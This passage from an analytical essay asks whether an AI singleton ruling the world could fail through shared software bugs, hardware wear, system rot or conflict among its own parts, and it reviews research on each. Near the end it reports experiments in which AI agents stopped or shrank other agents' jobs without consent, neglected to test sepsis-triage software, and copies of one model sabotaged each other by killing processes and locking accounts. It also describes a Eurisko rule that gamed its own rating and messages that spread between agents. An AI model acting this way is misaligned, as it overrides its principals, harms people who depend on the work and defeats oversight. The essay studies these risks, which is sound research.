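The answer then depends on *β*, which is hard to measure. Engineers often estimate it with a checklist. The one in an international standard for safety equipment gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make the safety decisions, though Rausand and Lundteigen note criticism that its scores seem arbitrary. For identical copies of one AI, *β* could be much higher, because two exact copies with the same input and internal state will normally make the same mistake.

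The model overstates the danger in one respect, since real shared failures often leave some of the units working. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause events at US nuclear plants between 1997 and 2020. Only 69, about one in six, were complete failures of the redundant group. The events also fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

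Shared failures can evidently be made less common. But the nuclear record mostly covers equipment such as pumps, valves and generators, and researchers are still studying how often redundant software fails together. The nuclear industry could also learn from many reactors over several decades, whereas a singleton would have no others to learn from.

### Do separately written programs make the same mistakes?

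One defence is N-version programming, in which different teams write the same program separately, all the versions run, and the majority decides. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar points whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases, which they estimated to be equivalent to about twenty years of real use, and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

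Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right in more than 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of such inputs at about 127 if the programs had failed independently. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required.

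Knight and Leveson had tested one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. So they concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

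Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with AI in place of the students, using five AI coding systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 then made no mistakes in a million cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs were expected.

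Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Programs written in different languages by different companies' AI systems made this mistake.

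Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell about threefold, from 387 per program to 131 per group. About 68% of the groups never failed. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst single program. But a rough calculation from their figures suggests that, if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million cases, a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

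Language models also often give the same wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

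Random guessing is a weak baseline, because question writers include wrong options that look right, and people choose the same ones too. The multiple-choice result also covers only cases where both models are wrong, which may become rare. A system that errs a hundred times less often but shares twice the fraction of its errors still has fifty times fewer shared errors. Better AI could therefore have fewer common-cause failures overall, even as voting among different AIs becomes less effective against those that remain.

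### Making the copies differ on purpose

The programs in both experiments differed mostly by chance. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers go further, looking for ways parts could fail together and changing the designs to prevent it. An AI could do the same with its software. If someone had required half the programs in the 2026 test to use a different method for the circle problem, that shared mistake might have stayed in the minority. An AI could also have separate groups of systems write the specifications, in case errors start there. Shape of Code's author knew of no published study on how much a common specification contributes to shared mistakes.

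It would be hard to confirm that versions of the AI differed enough to fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show this for software that has to be extremely reliable. A tester looking for one failure in a billion hours would have to run the system for about 114,000 years. A superintelligent AI could run a million copies side by side and finish in six weeks, but it would still have to test those copies under the conditions the real system would face, including any it had failed to imagine.

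A system that runs differing versions of a program also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and if their results differed too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. In the Swedish railway system around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Both designs respond to disagreement by stopping, which is safe because a stopped train or a disconnected flap system is safe. If a ruling AI ran the world's food and power, stopping everything would cause the disaster the safeguard was meant to prevent. The AI would need at least three versions and a rule for continuing when no two agreed. Versions that differ enough to catch each other's mistakes might also disagree about what to do.

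### Staged updates and offline backups

A cheaper way to keep the copies different is to update them at different times. If a tenth of the machines always ran last year's software, a fault introduced this year could not stop them directly. The delay has to be long, since the AT&T and Microsoft faults lay dormant for weeks or months. Any bug already in last year's version would still be on every machine.

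An offline backup gives stronger protection because a disconnected machine can't receive a bad update or get caught in a chain reaction. It also preserves the AI's goals and knowledge from before the fault. But it preserves any bug the AI had when the backup was made too, so a restored copy would crash again if the same conditions persisted. Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to reset systems to a tested state has the same limit, because a reset removes everything that has gone wrong since the test but also restores any fault the test missed.

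Something also has to detect that the main system has stopped and start the backup. A simple timer could do this. The main system would send it a signal every hour, and if a day passed without one, the timer would switch the backup on. With only one timer, everything depends on a single part, which is von Neumann's problem of the last component again. With many timers, a broken network might make several backups start while the main system was still running, and each would then act as the ruler. Engineers know ways to handle this, such as letting a backup take over only if most of the timers have stopped receiving the signal, but the software for those rules can also contain bugs.

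### A small core with a proof

The AI could try to prove that its most important software is correct, instead of relying on different versions. Proving this for everything it runs would be an enormous task, but it could start with a small core, such as the programs that count votes and restore backups. If the core survived, it could rebuild the rest.

A proof also has an advantage over a review by another AI, because a simple program, the proof checker, can check each step regardless of any blind spots in the AI that wrote it. An AI reviewer may share those blind spots. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark the answers of others, it gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. Supervision by other AI systems, which is part of the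 stability argument above, would have this weakness if the supervisors were too similar to the systems they checked.

A proof would still depend on the specification, and Ron and colleagues found that the anti-missile specification left open which of two methods a program should use to measure an angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes gave different answers under the limited-precision comparison in the test. Someone would have had to choose one before proving anything, and if the choice was wrong, all the proved versions would share the error. A proof also depends on the hardware behaving as described.

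The 2026 experiment is encouraging about AI's ability to write small programs. More than half of the accepted programs made no mistakes in a million test cases, and companies have since released stronger models. But passing those tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, and a program for one launch decision is tiny compared with the software of a world government. The experiment also didn't cover software that runs for years and carries its past state forward, where a dormant fault would have time to develop.

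### Which faults remain

Redundancy deals with some of the faults that could crash a ruling AI far better than others.

| Fault | What spare copies achieve | What could still cause a total stop |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit or broken machine | Remove almost all of the risk | Errors in many copies before any repair |
| Loss of one site | Remove the risk if other sites can do the work | A disaster that reaches every site |
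| Bad update | Limit it, if some copies keep the old version | A fault that appears only after every copy has the update |
| Old bug in shared code | Nothing, unless the copies differ | An input or date that triggers the bug everywhere |
| Overload | Help if enough capacity stands idle | Retries and restarts that keep the load high |
| Wrong specification | Nothing | A situation that its authors misjudged |

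The lower half of the table shows a gap in the claim that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could end a dominant institution, because a bug that every copy shares is neither a natural disaster nor an attack. To end the AI's rule, though, the bug would have to stop every copy, make the backups unusable and prevent a restart, which is much harder than causing an outage.

Even a very small yearly risk matters over the timescales that Finnveden and colleagues consider. Suppose the chance of a shared stop is 0.0005 a year, as in the example above, and recovery fails in one case out of a hundred. The chance of a permanent stop is then 5 in a million each year. At that constant rate, the system would have a 50% chance of lasting about 140,000 years, far longer than recorded history but far short of a million years. Both inputs are invented, and an AI that learned from each near miss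 could lower both risks.

The AI could also stop changing. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation on Earth that is willing to give up growth and new technology. An AI ruling such a civilisation would add no new bugs, and each year without a failure would be some evidence that the old bugs were harmless. But for as long as it ruled, it would have to make replacement parts to the same design or adapt its software to new designs.

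## Would it wear out or run short as it aged?

An AI that never changed its software would still age. Some programs slowly use up a fixed quantity, such as memory or the range of a counter, and stop abruptly when it runs out. Chips and robots break one at a time, so an AI that could no longer replace them would usually decline over years. An AI that kept changing might become harder to alter, as software and institutions tend to when they get older. Engineers have recorded full counters and broken chips in ordinary machines. The evidence that institutions become harder to change comes from companies, laws and empires, and is much more difficult to apply to an AI.

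### Counters, clocks and memory

The Boeing 787 airliner had a software fault that appeared only after 248 days of continuous power. Each of its four main generators has a control unit, and after that time a counter in the unit's software passed the largest number it could hold, which put the unit into a failsafe mode. If a crew had switched on all four units together, all four would have gone into failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would have lost all its alternating-current power, even in mid-flight. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory test. An FAA rule in the Federal Register (2015) required airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, at a cost of about $85 in labour each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced this routine with corrected software.

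The 2015 rule does not give the counter's size, but one that ticks a hundred times a second and can hold numbers up to 2³¹ would fit, because it overflows after a little over 248 days. The four generators gave no protection because their control units had started at the same time. If a crew had started them a week apart, they would have failed a week apart, and the others could have kept running.

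A timing error in the Patriot missile defence system grew until the system was useless. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by investigators for the US Congress, explains that the Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't be written exactly in decimals, so the computer's time was slightly wrong, and the error grew in proportion to how long the computer had been running. The computer used this time to predict where the radar should look next for an incoming missile.

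| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Radar looks in the wrong place by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the target was outside the area the radar searched. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

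Restarting the system would have reset its clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. Israeli data had revealed the drift two weeks before the attack, and the Army released a correction on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. The Army also warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for the drift to matter, because its designers had expected it to move every few hours.

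Memory leaks are a more common fault of this kind. A program reserves some memory, finishes using it and doesn't release it. A program that leaks one megabyte an hour on a machine with 64 gigabytes to spare will run normally for about seven years and then fail. Restarting the program frees the memory, so engineers restart many programs on a schedule even if nothing seems wrong.

A ruling AI could also restart its machines on a schedule, a few at a time, which would probably deal with most of these faults. But restarting every machine in the world at once would remove some of the protection, because they would all begin counting at the same moment.

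Restarts also don't reset a counter that measures time from a fixed date. Many programs count nanoseconds since the start of 1970 in a signed 64-bit number, which will overflow in 2262. Every copy that still used such a counter would reach the limit at the same moment, even if the AI had staggered its restarts. This is the clearest way for ageing alone to cause a sudden worldwide stop. It is also one of the easiest to prevent, since anyone who knows the size of a counter can work out the date, and the AI could test for the problem by setting a machine's clock to 2262. Slow errors that depend on real use, as in the Patriot, would be harder to find in advance.

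### How long would the machines last without replacements?

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and large groups of them fail often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or 0.84 per server per year, and hardware caused 78% of them. If each interruption had destroyed a server, 57% would have been gone within a year.

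Most interruptions do much less damage than that. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures among 504 GPUs in 55 days. Ten produced a GPU error code, and the recommended remedy for all ten was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. *Leto* (2026) cites two other records, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% and 73% of failures. The two figures differ partly because the groups of machines were very different in size and use. Interruption counts are therefore only an upper limit on how many machines are lost for good.

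The best record of how long GPUs last comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the machine ran 18,688 GPUs for nearly seven years, with three rounds of rework. About 22% of the 19,319 Titan units analysed in *SSH-Net* (2026) had either lost their connection to the server or suffered a memory error too large to correct. Some units served for only part of the period, so the share failing over a full seven years would be higher. Cooling also mattered. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the data as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the coolest part of Titan's cabinets survived three years, and between about 60% and over 90% survived six, depending on their position.

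The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that the system has survived so far. If the hazard rate *h* stays constant and replacement stops, the share of machines left after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−*ht*)

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 provides an older estimate of *h*. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* counts 148 interruptions from GPU failures and 72 from GPU memory among 16,384 GPUs in 54 days, or about 9% a year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts the rate for one widely used GPU at one failure per 50,000 hours, or 17.5% a year. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

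| Rate used | *h* per year | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, coolest part, first three years | 0.017 | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| Llama 3 counts | 0.09 | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| Epoch AI | 0.175 | 42% | 17% | 3% |
| IBM, lower figure | 0.24 | 30% | 9% | 1% |

Only the top row measures survival. The other rows count every failure as a dead machine, so they probably underestimate how long the machines would last. The top row may overestimate it for newer GPUs, which draw more power, and nobody has run a large group of GPUs for twenty years.

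The assumption of a constant hazard rate matters even more. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses a formula that allows for wear:

*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the timescale and *k* sets how the risk of failure changes with age. When *k* is 1, old machines are no more likely to fail than new ones, but when *k* is above 1, they wear out. Suppose 64% of machines still work after five years. If *k* is 1, 41% still work after ten years. If *k* is 3, only about 3% do, and after twenty years practically none do.

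Batteries, bearings and pumps usually fail more often as they age, while sudden chip faults occur at a closer to constant rate. Robots contain many bearings and batteries, so an AI that lost its factories might run short of working robots and cooling pumps long before it ran short of chips. Machines installed at the same time also tend to wear out at the same time, which could cause a surge of failures. Replacing a few every month would avoid this.

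Some of the failures come from a few weak machines, so failures may become less frequent once those machines are gone. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from faulty numbers to seven servers. In Lablup's cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

AI Impacts gives processors a lifespan of five to seven years, but that figure probably partly reflects when companies choose to replace them. Tom's Hardware reports an unnamed Google architect's estimate that heavily used GPUs last three years at most. Goedecke doubts that estimate, pointing out that the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Companies often discard working chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. An AI with no new chips would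 have good reason to keep using its old ones.

How long it could continue depends on how many machines it needs. At a loss of 9% a year, half are left after about eight years and a tenth after about 26. An AI that could run its essential services on a tenth of its machines would therefore have about a quarter of a century to restart chip production. To keep every machine running for ten years, it would need almost as many spares as working machines, assuming that spares don't deteriorate in storage. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a large system needs another 5–20% of capacity just to cover for GPUs that are temporarily down.

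Losing the chip supply would normally cause a slow decline, but a badly designed system could stop much earlier. In ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs work in step, so one failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. If failures came every 10 minutes, such a system would get nothing done even though almost all its chips were working. Meta's engineers divided the GPUs into groups so that the others could continue when one failed, which raised useful time to 80%. An AI that runs as many separate copies already has this protection.

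The AI would face a permanent shortage only if its supply chain stayed broken for decades. That could happen if each part of the chain needed products from another part that had also stopped, for example if a chip factory needed robots and the robot factory needed chips. It could also happen if the AI used up a material that it couldn't replace or recover from its own scrap. An AI able to take over the world would probably see either problem coming and keep reserves. It would have less time to respond to an energy shortage, because its chips would stop as soon as they lost power.

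### Could it outgrow its energy and materials?

A growing system can run short even if nothing breaks. If the AI's demand for energy rises by 10% a year, it will reach ten times today's level in about 24 years, but seven years before that it will be only half as high. If its power sources can provide at most ten times today's level, the AI has to change course while half the supply still seems spare.

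Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, argue that whole civilisations may fail in a similar way. They were trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of advanced life elsewhere, and they did not have a ruling AI in mind. Their starting point is an equation for the growth of cities:

d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^*b* − (*R*/*E*)*N*

*N* is the population, *Y*₀ sets the level of resources it handles, *R* is the upkeep of one individual, and *E* is the cost of adding another. Studies of cities find that wages, patents and total energy use rise faster than population, with an exponent *b* of around 1.2 for some measures. The usual explanation is that people in larger cities have more contacts with each other.

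If *b* is exactly 1, the population grows exponentially. If it is above 1, growth keeps speeding up, and the equation gives an infinite population after a finite time. Leaving out upkeep, that time is

*T* = *E* / [(*b* − 1)*Y*₀*N*^(*b*−1)]

Real resources would run out before then. A city can avoid this by inventing something, such as a more efficient way of using energy, that changes the equation's terms and starts a new cycle. But the population is now larger, so the next deadline comes sooner. With *b* at 1.2, a tenfold increase in population cuts the time available to 63% of what it was. Eventually the civilisation needs major inventions faster than it can make them, and it collapses or falls back to a lower level of activity. Wong and Bartlett call this asymptotic burnout.

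They conclude that if *b* is between 1 and 2, a civilisation could in principle meet every deadline forever, although something could go wrong at each one. If *b* is above 2, the times between deadlines add up to a finite total, which limits how long the civilisation can last. They think *b* might rise, perhaps even past 2, if exchanges between artificial agents came to dominate. However, the dividing line at 2 is right only if the population grows by roughly equal steps from one cycle to the next. If it grew by a constant factor instead, say tenfold each time, the total would be finite for any *b* above 1.

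Wong and Bartlett list their assumptions. The city equation has to be correct, social contact has to be what makes *b* greater than 1, a world joined by the internet has to grow like a single city, and civilisations on other planets have to follow the same rule. They write that there is no evidence yet for the idea. The equation has no term for a limited supply. It describes growth up to the point where resources would run out, but a separate argument is needed to show whether a crash or a levelling off follows.

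Applying the model to a singleton also assumes that the AI keeps growing. In Wong and Bartlett's account, a civilisation can avoid burnout by noticing where it is heading and aiming for stability instead, as governments did on a small scale when they banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A singleton could do this more easily than a world of competing countries, since no rival would overtake it. Burnout is therefore a serious possibility only for an AI whose goal rewards growth for its own sake, and even that AI would do worse by its own goal if it collapsed.

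### Do old systems become harder to change?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that having no rivals is itself a danger. He uses "rot" for a gradual loss of the ability to adapt. Rot is clearest in software. Programmers add features and fixes in a hurry, parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other, and each further change becomes harder. Eventually the owners usually throw the program away and write a new one. Laws accumulate in the same way, and the emperor Justinian had to have the Roman legal code reorganised and simplified. Hanson also cites research finding that older firms grow more slowly, that industries with very few firms innovate less, and that ancient states became more vulnerable with age.

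When a firm wears out, it closes and others take its customers, but a worn-out world government would have no outside competitors to replace it, and so less reason to reform. Hanson was writing about governments run by people, but another Overcoming Bias post extends the idea to AI. It doubts that a superintelligence could rule forever with its values intact, and says people who imagine this "have not sufficiently considered system rot".

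The evidence that an AI would wear out with age is mixed. Firms get slower as they age, but Hanson acknowledges that the rate at which they die does not seem to depend on age, which for chips would be called a constant hazard rate. Empires are a poor guide because many of them fell to invaders or rebels, and a secure singleton has neither. Evidence from software is more relevant, since an AI is software, but most of it comes from programs written by humans working to deadlines.

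Hanson grants several exceptions. People can maintain a car or a building almost indefinitely because its parts are separate enough to replace. Some programmers report that they have kept their software from decaying, though mostly when it was small and simple, when its surroundings were stable, or when they put enormous effort into redesign. Some generalist species, which can live in many environments, have stayed adaptable over immense periods even though each animal ages and dies. A reader of Overcoming Bias adds cities, whose streets, markets and rubbish collection keep working while the states around them collapse.

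Hanson suspects that every way to avoid decay has significant drawbacks, and that life simply evolved with them. Another reader of Overcoming Bias, who works with yeast, explains why copying may be easier than repair. If each repair fails with probability *P*, the chance that *n* repairs in a row all succeed is (1 − *P*)^*n*. With *P* at 10%, five repairs all succeed 59% of the time, and fifty all succeed only 0.5% of the time. A line of copies can continue if just one of the many copies in each generation is good. The reader goes back to a frozen stock of yeast after 50 to 100 doublings, and an AI could similarly return to a saved version of itself. That version would be free of decay but would lack everything the AI had learned since.

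### Could the ruler avoid having to adapt?

Another reader objected that Hanson was mixing up two problems. An ageing body fails to maintain itself, whereas an old firm struggles because it doesn't adapt when its surroundings change. Copies and spare parts help with maintenance but do little for a firm whose customers want something else. The reply in the same discussion was that repeated attempts to adapt are a further problem because they make a system fragile. This seems right for software, where the changes themselves tangle the code. It also suggests that an AI could avoid the tangle by not changing.

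Whether the AI could safely stay the same depends on how much control it has over its surroundings. Holden Karnofsky considers in *Weak point in “most important century”* whether advanced technology could give a society enough control to stay the same for billions of years. Past rulers failed to do this because they died, because new generations wanted different things, because they could not watch everyone, and because of droughts and other natural events. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove all of these causes, and that digital error correction could undo any unwanted change. He considers competition from other societies the most likely source of change to remain, but a singleton on Earth has no such competition.

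Hanson and Karnofsky therefore draw opposite conclusions from a ruler's lack of rivals, which reduces both the pressure to stay fit and the need to. Hanson's exception for software in a stable environment gives Karnofsky some support. Who is right depends on whether anything important would still change. An AI that ruled over living people would have to deal with new diseases, changes in the climate and whatever the people wanted next. It would have few such problems if it had frozen its world completely, though the people in it might be very unhappy.

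An AI could compromise by freezing some parts of its code and letting others change. One Overcoming Bias reader describes Urbit, a computing project whose version numbers count down like a temperature. Each change to a layer lowers its number, and at the lowest numbers the layer is effectively frozen. An AI could treat its most important code this way and keep adapting everything built on top. The upper layers could still become tangled, but the AI could replace them without changing the frozen code.

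### Would cheap rewriting keep it young?

Hanson's argument depends partly on how much work it takes to replace software. People put up with old software because writing a new version takes years and many programmers. An AI that could rewrite any program in an afternoon might always replace its programs before they got old.

The evidence on how AI-written code decays is thin. In Ron and colleagues' 2026 experiment, AI coding systems wrote many small programs that worked. But decay depends on how hard code is to change later, and the experiment measured only wrong answers. If an AI added poor code faster than people could, the system would decay sooner.

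A ruling AI would presumably write much better code than any model of 2026, but when it replaces an old program, working out what the new one must do may be harder than writing it. An old program often contains fixes for problems that everyone has forgotten, and it may be the only full record of what it is supposed to do. The AI could run the old and new versions side by side and compare their answers, but it would learn nothing about situations too rare to come up during the comparison.

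A complete rewrite is also a very large update, and every update risks introducing new bugs. An AI that rewrote itself often would avoid slow decay but risk a sudden crash more often. It could reduce that risk by rewriting one part at a time, if its parts were still separate enough. This is a reason to start early, since the parts are easiest to separate before they become tangled.

### When slow decline ends suddenly

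Gradual losses can also lead to an abrupt stop, because they use up the spare capacity that lets a system recover from small faults. Suppose a service receives 700 requests a second, or 1,400 when a brief fault sets off retries. If it can handle 2,000, it clears them. But if 9% of the remaining machines fail each year and are not replaced, capacity falls to 1,400 after about four years. The service would still answer every request on an ordinary day, but the same brief fault could then cause an overload that never clears by itself. The shortage would become obvious only after about twelve years, when capacity had fallen below 700.

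An AI that tracked its spare capacity could prevent this by closing less important services before the fourth year. People would then lose some of what the AI provided each year, instead of losing all of it at once.

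## Could its parts turn on each other?

A ruling AI with working hardware and plenty of spare capacity could still fail if its parts began to work against each other. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several ways this might start, including a small piece of self-copying code and a revolt by robots in space. A conflict bad enough to end the AI's operation would count as self-destruction, even if every part acted to preserve itself.

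### Why one AI would have many parts

Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires a single decision-making agency, but that agency could consist of any number of machines or programs. An AI that ran the world would have millions of jobs to do at once, and the simplest way to do them is to run many copies, as companies already do with their AI models. Some decisions would also have to be made locally, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth through optical fibre, which is too slow for equipment that has to cut off a faulty power line within a few hundredths of a second.

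A part or copy becomes a subagent when it pursues aims of its own. Most parts never would. For example, a program that controls a pump has no aims, and a copy that does the accounts may have only the aims of the whole system.

### Code that copies itself

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that self-replicating units could arise inside the AI and behave like viruses. Suppose the AI keeps a library of useful routines and sends the highest-rated ones to more machines. A routine that raised its own rating would spread even if it wasn't useful, taking up memory and processor time.

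They write that a self-replicating rule of this kind killed Eurisko, which they call the first self-improving AI. Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976. It followed rules of thumb to look for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and chip design, and it could write new rules and change its own code.

Lenat's own account, in *EURISKO* (1983), doesn't support the story. It describes a rule called H59 that quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Whenever the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so took credit for other rules' work. Lenat doesn't say that H59 copied itself, and the program survived it. Because the rules could alter any safeguard in the ordinary code, Lenat's team finally protected a small layer of code from changes by the rest of the system. Another rule called for deleting every rule the machine had written,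 and it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

The program also came close to destroying itself in a different way, without a replicating rule. After discovering a basic type of data in Lisp, its programming language, it could overwrite that data and wreck the environment it ran in. Lenat found this hard to prevent.

Turchin and Denkenberger cite Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) as their source. Its abstract is about how such programs discover and represent ideas, and mentions no fatal rule. The story may have grown out of a comparison to viruses. In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that some of Eurisko's rules "resembled viruses", and give the credit-taking trick as their example. Elsewhere in their paper, Turchin and Denkenberger mention a Eurisko rule that hacked the program's internal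 measure of value, which fits Lenat's account much better.

The evidence is firmer that self-copying code can appear without anyone writing it. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and split it again. A program could overwrite itself and its partner, but nothing rewarded it for doing so. Stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

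Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute this mainly to programs modifying themselves and each other. A later study of the same system, *BFF* (2026), acknowledges that randomness also finds self-replicators quickly, which would make the result less surprising. The programming language matters too. No replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a very minimal language in which the shortest hand-written replicators are much longer.

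Some replicators can live off others. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts an older experiment called Tierra, in which Thomas Ray released a hand-written self-copying program into a virtual computer. Its mutated descendants competed for memory and processor time, and some became parasites.

All these experiments let programs write into their neighbours' memory, which ordinary operating systems prevent and a ruling AI surely would too. Text is a more likely route today, because AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) read each other's messages, and a message can contain an instruction to pass it on. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) reviews research on this kind of spread, including a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the risk easy to reduce for now.

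### Subgoals that become subagents

If a ruling AI gives one part the job of keeping hospitals powered and another the job of saving fuel, and judges each by its own results, each part may do its job at the other's expense. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that such subgoals could grow into subagents that fight for resources and dominance, and compare this to struggles inside human minds and nations. The AI could prevent the conflict by deciding which goal comes first, unless it had left that decision to the parts.

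*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested current AI agents in a similar position. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. For comparison, a single agent did the same work for all the researchers.

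| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams scored lower. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues linked the lower scores to this inactivity, to when the agents started, and especially to spending on jobs that no agent finished. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because an agent was setting priorities.

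These agents served people with different wishes. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave every agent the same goals, which makes the agents more like the parts of a single ruling AI. A team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. A single agent working alone faced the same choice.

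With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so greater capability did not reliably widen or narrow the gap.

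The main explanation for the sepsis result was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated that these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap, although the link was weaker on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and give every agent a written safety specification.

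The sepsis experiment involved no fighting, and in the computing experiment the low scores of larger teams coincided with wasted spending and idle agents. Parts that neglected their work or coordinated poorly could let a ruling AI's services decay, but they would not attack one another.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. Over four hours, copies of every model tested came to treat the others as saboteurs and sabotaged them in return, shutting down their processes and locking their accounts.

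The outcomes varied by model, with 120 runs for each. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one copy locked out the rest or the conflict never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one copy first won by force and then backed down. Although the copies had identical training, three incompatible instructions were enough to set them against each other. A ruler that gave its parts consistent instructions would avoid this cause of conflict, but it might be difficult to guarantee consistency across millions of parts.

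### Forks and successors

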